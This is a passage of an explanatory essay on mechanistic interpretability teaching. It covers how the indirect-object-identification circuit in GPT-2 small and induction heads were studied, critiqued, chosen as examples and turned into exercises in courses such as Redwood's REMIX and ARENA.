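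The researchers also used the three-step rule to look for sentences that would cause the model to make errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses means both names are repeated, so the rule gives no answer. GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. The rule correctly predicted that the model would make more errors, but it cannot explain how the model still ranked "Mary" higher in about three-quarters of cases.

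The account leaves out parts of the mechanism. The circuit contains no MLP layers, though the model can't do the task without them. Removing the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any of the others alone does little, but removing all the others together lowers the difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

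The results are averages over 15 templates, but the logit difference varies across prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40%. The team thought it likely that different templates use subtly different circuits. A co-author later applied causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other prompts wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap is harmless. The model kept 50% of its logit difference when the MLP layers stayed available on every path, but only 22% when the test preserved just the direct connections between heads.

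### What the negative and backup heads do

The negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, which seems odd. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge, which would reduce the training penalty when the model is confidently wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found a more general explanation. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love", and head 10.7 suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war". In an IOI sentence, the layer 9 name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, so head 10.7 suppresses it too.

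To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues stripped out everything else it does. They kept only its downward push on the tokens it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared the effect on the model's output with the effect of removing the head's direct contribution altogether:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

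$D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. On an open copy of GPT-2's training data, the share was 76.9%. The head's weights support the same conclusion, since for 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

Copy suppression also partly explains the model's surprising ability to compensate when the name movers are removed. Without them, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the removal and attributed 39% of the total compensation to heads 10.7 and 11.10. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so removing the name movers lets them copy it themselves. Researchers only partly understand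 how the name movers reduce this attention, because deleting the direction that represents "Mary" from the name movers' output had little effect on most backup heads.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least that part of the compensation can arise without it.

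The word "backup" suggests a spare part that sits idle until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by weakening the name movers gradually. They took 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their values on one sentence to their values on the other. For each later head $r$, they fitted a line

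$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $E_r$ is the head's contribution to the right answer, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal model and $\lambda = -1$ is the full exchange. An idle spare would contribute nothing extra until the signal fell below some level, and then jump. Seven of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11 instead followed roughly straight lines with negative slopes. As the name movers' signal weakened, these heads gave steadily more support to the right answer, which means that the intact name movers had been holding them back all along. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, about seven times the next largest.

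This is good evidence against a switch, though it covers only ten heads on one task. Ahmad and colleagues checked their lines on held-out steps that fell between the fitted ones, so a gentle curve would also have passed. Two of the heads listed as backups in the original circuit, 10.1 and 10.6, did not respond measurably.

### How much the 87% depends on the test

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, calls IOI the most replicated task in that literature. Researchers scrutinized the faithfulness score early on. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed only how they tested it.

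Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The score fell when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies, or when they filled in activations from a single three-name prompt instead of an average. Averaging over more three-name prompts raised the score, and BABA sentences scored higher than ABBA ones.

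The percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. On the real prompts, the second method also gave higher scores, and it showed how much they vary. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

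The 87% figure therefore depends on both the circuit and the test, though none of this shows that Wang and colleagues picked the wrong heads. Miller and colleagues point out that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting the other components to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit would have to include the components that compute it. Replacing them with their averages over three-name prompts supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

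### Other prompts, and the model's mistakes

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) returned to sentences that repeat both names. They added "Mary was happy" to one set of 200 prompts and a further sentence about Mary to another, and compared the isolated circuit with the full model.

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
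|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The three-step rule should fail on the last two rows. The full model does get worse on them, but the isolated circuit hardly does. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit is tested. The original circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads' outputs only at the second "John", so the test replaces their outputs at every other position with averages. This removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated, which in effect identifies "John" as the wrong answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John".

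When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found the same heads, with extra connections from the added words. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but the three-step rule, which is what most students will remember, does not generalise.

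GPT-2 small does not always do the task in the same way, even within the original templates. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. The circuits fell into clear groups, which in GPT-2 small depended heavily on which name came first. Heads received different signals in different groups, so a single average circuit blends several ways of finding the right name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) automatically found a circuit for each name order and tested both circuits on both orders. Both scored higher on BABA sentences, but this is weak evidence because the circuits kept only 5% of the model's connections and no score exceeded 0.20.

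A more serious gap is that the circuit rarely reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found 884 mistakes among 100,000 ordinary IOI prompts. When they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of those, the circuit chose the correct name. The average logit difference barely reflects this disagreement because the model's errors are so rare.

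Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors, and added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of errors.

Many of the recovered errors depended on the *object* in the sentence, which is not part of the three-step rule. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 newly reproduced errors and changed what the restored heads carried from the object's position, as if John had given a snack instead of, say, a bone. This corrected 107 of them. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Information about the object therefore reaches the name movers partly through the S-inhibition heads, and it sometimes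 shifts the choice towards the wrong name. The team behind the original circuit had guessed, but not tested, that the object's meaning might interfere in this way.

### Whether other models use the same heads

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again affected the logits directly, but not all of them attended to the two names. Later work found bigger differences. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that no head in Google's Gemma-3-4B recovers more than 27% of the effect of swapping the two names' roles, so the work seems to be spread over many heads. The number of heads needed varies even among models with GPT-2 small's design. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that it takes three heads to pass a threshold in the original model, but two in each of five retrained copies.

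*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models of roughly a billion parameters and found that each depends on different heads. In one of them, removing the previous-token heads cut accuracy by 82 percentage points. Removing the heads that looked like name movers raised it by 7 points, which would normally suggest that they play no useful part. But removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy by 53 points. Looking only at attention patterns, or removing only one class of heads at a time, would have given the wrong idea of how this model does the task.

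### What the circuit adds as an exercise

These results make the IOI circuit a poor template for other models, but it still works as a second exercise. It shows beginners that the methods they have tried on a toy model can also work on one trained for general use. It also requires them to work out how the heads affect one another, as well as which heads matter. Activation patching can show that the S-inhibition heads matter, but beginners need path patching to show that these heads act through the name movers' queries.

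A student who has already identified head 5.5 by the stripe in its attention pattern will find it in this circuit too, with a different role. The label "induction head" describes only what it does on repeated sequences. The name mover heads show that a component can be important even if the model performs well without it. In a notebook, anyone can remove the three heads that write the answer and see that the logit difference barely changes.

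Students can check their work against the list of 26 heads, but a different set isn't necessarily a mistake. The student may have used different sentences or a different kind of ablation.

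## How the tasks were selected

Researchers found both circuits by looking where they expected to find something they could explain, rather than by sampling language model behavior at random. They made this selection before anyone had taught either circuit.

Elhage and colleagues came to induction heads through their choice of model. They thought modern language models, such as the 96-layer GPT-3, were too complex to tackle directly, so they started with very small attention-only models and planned to work up to larger ones. They then found induction heads among the structures these small models had learned.

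Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification (IOI) as the behaviour to study because it is "linguistically meaningful" and has an algorithm that people can understand. The algorithm is to predict whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause. On their templates, this gives the same answer as the three-step rule about repeated names.

### What Redwood asked for

In 2022, while its IOI paper was still forthcoming, Redwood Research appealed for more behaviours to study in *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*. It wanted tasks with three properties:

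1. The task occurs in the model's training text. Ideally, a regular expression (a formula for matching patterns in text) could pick out exactly the passages where it arises.
2. A simple heuristic solves it, preferably one that a Python function could carry out. The heuristic may sometimes fail, since not every acronym is made of first letters.
3. GPT-2 small follows the heuristic. Redwood set a low bar here because it considered the model "frankly not that good at most things". The right answer needed a high enough probability, but it didn't have to be the model's top prediction.

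The first property rules out puzzles the model had no reason to learn. The other two make it likely that an algorithm exists and that researchers will recognise it.

Redwood judged that induction and acronyms met these conditions best. Its example of induction was a complicated name such as "Tchaikovsky", which takes four tokens and is easier for the model to complete the second time it appears. Its example of an acronym was "Big Government Agency (", which the model completes with "BGA". A regular expression can find a run of capitalised words followed by their initials in brackets. Redwood called IOI "less ideal" in this one respect, because it is harder to search a large body of text for exactly the sentences that involve an indirect object.

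The other candidates included:

- writing an email address for someone whose name and employer appear in the text;
- subject-verb agreement, where "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" even though "cabinet" is singular;
- increasing citation numbers, so that [2] follows [1];
- variations on induction and IOI, such as choosing among more than two names or inferring a surname from a relative's name.

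Redwood was less excited about closing brackets, docstrings (the descriptions programmers write inside Python functions) and close variations of known examples, although its own list contained several of these variations. It did not explain these preferences, and researchers later found a mechanism for brackets that people could follow. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a model that represents how deeply brackets are nested by the strength of one feature, averaged over the text so far. The researchers inferred that a longer text should dilute the average and cause the model to misjudge the depth. They had again chosen their three hand-analysed tasks for apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each circuit.

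Some of the replies to Redwood described behaviors similar to ones that researchers later published circuits for. One reader noticed that GPT-2 small tends to give a later year after "from 1874 to", which is close to the greater-than task. Another noticed that it completes "Lisa is great. I really like" with "her", which is close to the gendered-pronoun task.

Redwood's criteria can't be why researchers first studied induction or IOI, since induction heads were already public and Redwood had already investigated IOI. The criteria describe what the early successes had in common, and Redwood then used them to look for similar tasks.

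### Working under the streetlight

The IOI team explained its choice more fully. It wanted to study a real language model because the lessons seemed more likely to carry over to larger ones, and it hoped to find evidence that interpreting large models wasn't doomed to fail. A real model was harder to study, but the team kept the task easy by looking for one that was crisp and algorithmic, rather than a loose association such as one word often following another.

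An algorithm has discrete steps, so the team thought discrete components were more likely to carry them out. It also expected an algorithmic task to depend mostly on a single circuit, whereas a vaguer behaviour might depend on many. That expectation held up only partly, since Franco and colleagues later found prompt-specific circuits. Algorithmic tasks were also practical, because researchers can generate prompts from a template and change one fact at a time, which makes activation patching results much easier to interpret.

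The team called this approach "streetlight interpretability", because researchers study the behaviours they can see clearly and remain unaware of the rest. By choosing tasks they expect to succeed at, they select for behaviours that are easy to interpret. The team warned that IOI was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general and of the behaviours people might most want to understand. It suspected that most language model behaviours consist of huge numbers of correlations and heuristics spread across many components.

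That warning limits what the IOI result can show. Wang and colleagues present it as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible. It shows that at least one natural behaviour in a real language model can be analysed this way, which wasn't obvious beforehand, but it is very weak evidence of how many others can be. If only 5% of behaviours were tractable but researchers could recognise them in advance, they would still succeed nearly every time, and their published circuits would look just as encouraging as if the share were 90%.

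Researchers have explained everything that certain small models do on their training data, but doing the same for a language model was intractable. They therefore had to choose a behaviour to study, and one with a clear right answer was a sensible place to start. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes this choice as the first step of the usual workflow, and says researchers mostly choose a clearly defined behaviour because a vague one would mix several circuits together.

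Choosing tasks this way becomes a problem when nearly everyone does it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the team's phrase to describe a weakness of the whole field, and reports that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have been less successful.

### What makes a task suitable for a beginner

Redwood was looking for research subjects, which need not make good exercises. Nanda gave newcomers a different set of criteria, aimed at problems they could realistically solve:

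- The answer is a single token. Once a model has produced the first token of a longer answer, the rest may be much easier and may depend on other, simpler circuits. The right and wrong answers might also share their first token.
- There are two natural candidates, one right and one wrong, so a student can track their logit difference.
- The structure is common in the training text, so the model has an incentive to devote parameters to it.
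- The task has an algorithmic flavour, so a student can write down how a transformer might solve it and then test the guess.

Nanda considered IOI a great example of all this. He also said that the real goal is research on less cherry-picked problems, and recommended starting with tractable ones to learn the skills.

The last two criteria overlap with Redwood's, so there are six in total. Redwood gave an overall verdict only on the first three tasks below. The entries for the other two are rougher judgements.

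| Task | Common in training text | Easy to find by pattern search | Simple rule | GPT-2 small does it | Single-token answer | Two natural candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IOI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with suitable names | Yes |
| Acronyms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Subject-verb agreement | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
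| Email addresses | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |

The rule for subject-verb agreement is easy to state, but it is hard to write a short program that finds the subject in every sentence. People form email addresses from their names in several ways, so no single rule covers the addresses, even though they are easy to search for.

Induction and IOI each fail one criterion, but this hardly matters for teaching. A repeated random sequence has no natural wrong answer to use in a logit difference, so students can look at the attention stripe and the fall in loss instead. IOI sentences are hard to find in a training corpus, but students generate them from templates.

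IOI meets all four of Nanda's criteria, but he wrote them after the IOI paper came out, and that paper was the main inspiration for his advice on finding circuits in real models. The criteria partly describe IOI, so they can't independently explain why it became the standard example.

### Acronyms as a test case

The acronym task met Redwood's criteria better than IOI did, and Nanda suggested it to newcomers as a problem to work on. If those criteria had determined which tasks became standard, it would have been a natural second exercise after induction.

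In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) analysed the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict three-letter acronyms. They chose the task mainly because its answer takes three tokens, and they believed theirs was the first mechanistic study of a multi-token behaviour. Nanda had advised beginners to avoid tasks with multi-token answers.

The acronym prompts were awkward to build because GPT-2's tokenizer often merges common strings. "ABC" is one token, for example, and the researchers needed acronyms that split into exactly three. Only 2,740 of the 17,576 three-letter combinations do. They also needed nouns that split into a capital letter and a remainder, which left 381 of the original 6,775. From these they built 800 prompts with made-up names such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which should continue with "WVZ". The model can't have memorised such an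 acronym. Redwood saw an advantage in acronyms because researchers can pull real cases straight out of a corpus, but the study made no use of this.

GPT-2 small does the task well. On average, its logit for the right letter is 2.22 higher than for the strongest wrong capital letter, or about nine times the probability. García-Carrasco and colleagues identified eight heads responsible by patching in activations from prompts that changed the current word, the earlier words or the letters already written.

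Four of these, heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, contribute most to the prediction and are called *letter movers*. Once the model has written "W", these heads attend from that position to the capital letter of "Vibe" and raise the logit of "V". Their combined weights, analysed without any prompts, show the same copying behaviour, since they take a capital letter with a space before it and favour the same letter without the space. The other four heads carry information about the previous word's initial. This helps the letter movers attend to the right word, though they get the same information more directly from the letter just written.

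The first letter is a different problem, because the model has not written anything yet that could show where it is in the acronym. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third words barely changed where head 8.11 attended, but swapping how strongly certain heads attended from those words to the start of the text changed it much more. Attention to the start generally falls as a text goes on, so its strength gives later heads a rough indication of position.

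Five of the eight heads in the acronym circuit also belong to the 26-head IOI circuit, including the name mover 9.9 and both previous-token heads. Eight heads chosen at random would typically include only one or two from the IOI circuit. Students could therefore have learned many of the same components from the acronym circuit, which is less than a third of the size.

When the researchers replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, the eight heads performed slightly better than the full model. But these averages were taken over the acronym prompts, which all had the same layout, so they kept whatever the replaced heads contribute about that layout. The IOI team's early averages had similarly kept the fact that a name was repeated. The result supports the account of how the letters are copied, but not the idea that the model needs only eight heads to recognise and write an acronym.

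García-Carrasco and colleagues used TransformerLens and named a public repository for reproducing their experiments and figures. Researchers can use such code, but beginners need explanations, intermediate questions and solutions, and no acronym tutorial with these seems to have become widely used. IOI had a two-year head start, since Wang and colleagues released code for all their experiments with the 2022 paper, and a notebook that reproduced the key results was also available.

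The acronym case shows that meeting Redwood's criteria was not enough, but it doesn't prove that being first was decisive. Acronyms also fail two of Nanda's criteria, so people might have preferred IOI as an exercise even if both papers had appeared on the same day. Subject-verb agreement is a fairer comparison. It has single-token answers and an obvious pair of candidates, "is" and "are", but Redwood did not publish a full circuit for it alongside IOI. Most likely, a task had to fit the criteria to be considered, and an early paper with working code then determined which one people taught. This explanation is plausible but undocumented, and there are few tasks to compare.

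The examples chosen to demonstrate a newer method give this account some support. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how interpretable features contribute to one prediction. Its opening case study was an acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The model's tokenizer treats those three letters as a single token, which removed the old difficulty. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then released *circuit-tracer*, a library for drawing such graphs. Their first illustration uses "The keys on the cabinet", almost the same phrase as Redwood's example of subject-verb agreement. The first command-line example on the package page also uses an acronym, with every letter but the last already filled in.

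## How the two circuits entered notebooks, bootcamps and ARENA

The IOI paper's path into courses is partly documented. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and wrote its IOI exercises, has said that he started from a notebook Nanda had already written. Induction heads entered courses through several groups, which each wrote their own exercises.

### Exercises with no computer

The early exercises on induction heads needed only pen and paper. In 2021 Anthropic published a set on Transformer Circuits, its interpretability research website, to accompany "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits". Readers write out attention head weights by hand, which the team had found useful for making sure it understood the mechanism down to individual parameters. In two of the three exercises, readers build an induction head.

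The first exercise is a warm-up in which the reader chooses weights for two heads in successive layers. Each head looks one position back, and together they also copy information from two positions back. In the worked example, the pair uses seven-eighths of its capacity for looking one position back and one-eighth for copying from two positions back.

The second exercise builds the "pointer arithmetic" version of an induction head, which Olsson and colleagues later reported in GPT-2. It assumes that the model stores position $n$ as pairs of numbers $(\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$, so that a rotation moves the position forward by one:

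$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos \alpha n\\ \sin \alpha n\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos \alpha (n+1)\\ \sin \alpha (n+1)\end{pmatrix}$$

The reader first writes a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token without attending to the current token itself. That head copies the position of the earlier occurrence, and a second head rotates the copied position forward and attends there. In the third exercise, the reader writes the K-composition version, which suits models whose attention heads can't copy positions in this way.

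Nobody could set the same kind of exercise for IOI, because the circuit involves 26 heads and Wang and colleagues never worked out how the induction heads among them encode their signal.

Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, a self-study course on topics relevant to aligning large language models, moved the task to a real model. Its interpretability topic asks learners to find the induction heads in GPT-2. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes one learner's attempt, which took about eight hours, most of it spent on ARENA's explanations and helper functions. By then, someone following a different curriculum could still learn the circuit from ARENA.

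### Redwood's bootcamps

Redwood Research ran its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January and August 2022, with 28 participants in the first round and about 40 places planned for the second. MLAB mainly taught general machine learning skills, but IOI came up in a talk at the second round. McDougall first understood the circuit from that talk, and in early 2023 he explained it to participants at a Boston bootcamp modelled on MLAB.

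The talk came before the paper. When Redwood Research invited applications for its next programme that autumn, it still described the IOI work as forthcoming. People close to Redwood could therefore learn about the circuit, and start thinking about how to explain it, before others could read about it.

The next programme was REMIX, a month-long research effort that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23. Redwood expected to take 30 to 50 people, who did not need any experience of interpretability, and set aside the first week for training. The planned schedule was:

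- **Monday:** learn Redwood's software for intervening on models.
- **Tuesday:** replicate results about induction heads in a small language model.
- **Wednesday:** test an explanation of those heads with causal scrubbing.
- **Thursday:** replicate results on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance.
- **Friday:** replicate some of the IOI results.

A training week needs exercises with known answers, which gave Redwood a reason to pick these three examples. In the same announcement, it listed induction heads, balanced parentheses and IOI as its successful investigations so far. It had also studied how a model chooses between "is" and "was", but early results suggested a huge number of small effects, and the week had no session on that.

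Both circuits were already in a second curriculum, REMIX, which used Redwood's own software library instead of Nanda's TransformerLens. In the case of IOI, however, Redwood was teaching its own work.

### Two notebooks in one library

Wang and colleagues released their IOI code in a modified copy of EasyTransformer, the library that Nanda later renamed TransformerLens. Nanda then used the two circuits in the library's teaching notebooks. The main demo introduces TransformerLens with GPT-2 small and includes a search for induction heads. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses IOI to show what a research project might look like.

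This probably did a lot to make the two circuits standard. A programmer who opened the notebooks only to learn the library would still come across both circuits. Someone who wanted to study another behaviour could copy the IOI code and change the prompts. Nanda kept the code simple and generic for that purpose.

Nanda tried to reproduce only part of the paper. He wrote that he would "skimp on rigour" and look for suggestive evidence quickly. His notebook uses eight sentences, while Wang and colleagues used 100,000. The average logit difference is 3.55, almost the same as theirs, but the values for individual sentences range from 1.72 to 5.77. This shortcut was an advantage for a course because a student could get to the main result without first learning the paper's more complicated methods.

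### How McDougall turned a notebook into a course

To make new ARENA material, McDougall starts from existing source code, preferably a self-contained notebook with visible output. He replicates the main results until he understands them, then converts his own notebook into exercises.

McDougall started the IOI exercises from Nanda's exploratory notebook. He did most of the replication in one intense weekend, as he did for two other sets of exercises, and took the later parts directly from the paper. Most of the new code was for path patching. He had to write several versions, some of them complicated, and used the simplest case, a patch from one component straight to the final residual stream, as the first path patching exercise. He then combined the versions into one function and used it to reproduce the paper's check that each head in the circuit is needed.

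Much of the final text began as explanations he wrote for himself after working out something he hadn't understood. Where he had got stuck, he usually gave students a hint. He split the code into functions so that each exercise would test one idea, and tried to end every section with a satisfying result, such as a plot.

The rule about starting from something concrete favours circuits that already have a notebook. For IOI, a public notebook already loads the model, builds suitable prompts, explains each experiment and plots the results. A course writer with one free weekend could therefore finish an IOI exercise by filling in the missing parts and writing questions for students. For the acronym circuit, the same writer would start from the researchers' own code and could spend the whole weekend making it suitable for beginners.

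Once the IOI exercise is public, with tests, hints and worked solutions, the next course writer has even more to start from. IOI's advantage can grow this way even if no one involved thinks it is the better example.

The first round of this process is documented for IOI. There is some evidence of later rounds, though more of it concerns induction heads. The learner working through Hilton's curriculum relied on ARENA, and a class handbook from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University recommends McDougall's walkthrough of induction heads.

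But McDougall's account doesn't establish why he chose IOI. His three stages begin after he has picked a topic, and he does not describe comparing IOI with other circuits. A topic without a good notebook takes more work to turn into exercises, but a course writer with enough interest or help may still choose it. For his exercises on function vectors, McDougall had only a demo of how to use nnsight, another library for working with model internals. He built the rest from the paper and could ask some of its authors questions because he was collaborating with them.

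McDougall also says that a suitable topic should be an active area of research, teach both theory and coding, and need little computing power. IOI met all three conditions when he wrote the exercises. Researchers were still publishing new work on the circuit in 2026, so he had little reason to remove it for lack of active research.

One topic that failed was a method he calls "causal tracing". He left it out because it was no longer a very active area, had few distinct ideas for students to learn, and seemed unsatisfying to implement, since most of the work was carefully following an exact algorithm. The obvious model to practise on was Redwood's parentheses classifier, but he found Redwood's write-up very long and too dependent on the details of that one model.

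He probably meant causal scrubbing, which Redwood had used on the parentheses classifier. Causal tracing was an earlier name for activation patching, which his IOI exercises teach. If he did mean causal scrubbing, his explanation also helps to account for why ARENA's 2026 topic lists include two of REMIX's three examples, induction heads and IOI, but not balanced parentheses.

### What students do

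In the induction exercise, students run the repeated-token test on a model they have not examined before. They first look for the diagonal stripe, then write a function that scores every head so they don't have to inspect 144 plots. Finally, they check how the high-scoring heads affect the logits.

Nanda's code for scoring induction heads can also find previous-token and duplicate-token heads. With a block of 100 tokens, an induction head attends 99 positions back. Changing that distance to 1 finds previous-token heads, and changing it to 100 finds duplicate-token heads. His notebook prints the scores for the first three heads in each of the first three layers of GPT-2 small. Of these nine, head 2.2 has the highest previous-token score, at 0.482, and head 0.1 has the highest duplicate-token score, at 0.132. Both belong to the IOI circuit, so a student can find parts of that circuit using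 random tokens instead of IOI sentences.

The IOI exercise is longer. The order below follows Nanda's notebook up to the sixth step, and McDougall added the last step from the paper.

1. Students load GPT-2 small, write sentences with the names in both roles, and check that the model prefers the right name. Each sentence must have the same number of tokens, or the later comparisons won't line up.
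2. They guess how a transformer might solve the task. Nanda offers two possibilities. The model could gather all the names and then delete the repeated one, or it could stop a head from attending to the repeated one in the first place. He admits that he is "cheating somewhat", since he already knows that the second is right.
3. They split the logit difference into contributions from each layer and then each head. Nearly all of it comes from the attention heads in layer 9, which include two of the name movers.
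4. They patch activations between sentences that differ only in who gives the object. A heatmap of the results shows the important information at the second "John" until about layer 7, after which it moves to the final word.
5. They repeat the experiment for individual heads, and then patch where a head attends separately from what it carries. The early and late heads matter because of where they attend, and the middle heads because of what they carry.
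6. They compare their results with the published circuit.
7. They use path patching to work out how the heads connect, and reproduce more of the paper's results.

For the patching steps, Nanda puts the logit difference $d$ on a scale where 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the right answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

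Swapping the giver turns the average difference from 3.55 into −3.55, so a patch that leaves the model undecided between the names scores 0.5.

By the sixth step, students have found the duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name mover heads without the paper's more elaborate methods. At the end of the notebook, Nanda identifies the circuit's induction heads by running the model on repeated text.

### ARENA in 2026

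ARENA drew on earlier courses from the start. Its second round combined Hilton's curriculum, MLAB and feedback from the first round, and included an eight-day chapter on transformers and mechanistic interpretability. By 2026 that chapter covered more topics in five days.

ARENA ran its seventh round in January and early February 2026, and its interpretability week covered both induction heads and IOI. The guest speakers that week were McDougall, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the IOI paper, so some of the people who had discovered the circuits, explained them and turned them into teaching material were still helping to teach them.

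In February and March McDougall made the largest expansion of the material so far. He added exercises on attribution graphs and on activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. He also expanded the exercises on linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations. A new chapter on alignment science has five sets of exercises on subjects such as emergent misalignment and models that resist being shut down. Each set takes a day or two, so the chapter could take longer than the interpretability week.

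ARENA now teaches induction heads in its introduction to mechanistic interpretability, which McDougall recommends as groundwork for some of the new material. IOI comes first in a later section on circuits, followed by attribution graphs, and is now easier to skip because students can do the new exercises without it.

The rule about starting from something concrete still applies, but it now helps newer topics too. The activation oracle exercises closely follow a demo notebook that the original researchers released. Coding agents may also weaken the advantage of an old notebook, since a student can ask one to write a first version for almost any paper. McDougall used to advise students against using an AI coding assistant. He now leans towards recommending that more of them use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He argues that prepared material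 still offers tested code, a sensible order and warnings about how an experiment can mislead.

The eighth round, in May and June, was the first to use the expanded material. ARENA again listed both circuits as topics, alongside activation oracles and attribution graphs. In both 2026 rounds, participants rated their own skills before and after the course.

| | January 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
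| Participants | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits, out of 10 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Confidence in interpretability overall, out of 10 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Named interpretability as their favourite part | 15 | 9 |
| Estimated time to learn the week's material alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

Participants felt much more able to identify a circuit, but these ratings do not measure whether they could find one that nobody had analysed. ARENA had no control group and did not test the skill directly. Confidence also rose in other skills. In the summer round, confidence in building one kind of reinforcement learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9.

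The more crowded week may not fully explain the lower final rating in summer. Several participants found the pace too fast, and some said that they and others got only about halfway through the intended material. But final ratings were lower in other subjects too, including a drop from 9.3 to 8.1 for designing evaluations. The summer group had more academics from outside AI safety, who may have rated themselves more cautiously.

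Interpretability was still the most popular part of the summer course. One participant asked whether ARENA should emphasize it less, given changing priorities in industry. ARENA said in its report that it took feedback on the week seriously and was considering improvements. The question is weak evidence of discontent with these two circuits, because it came from one of 26 people and was about interpretability as a whole.

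ARENA's in-person course received 571 applications for the summer round, and 26 people finished. The exercises are free online, so ARENA's choice of examples can affect many people who never attend.

### What other courses teach

University courses have less reason to follow ARENA, because many are built around readings and can replace a paper from one term to the next. Their syllabuses cover the two circuits to quite different degrees.

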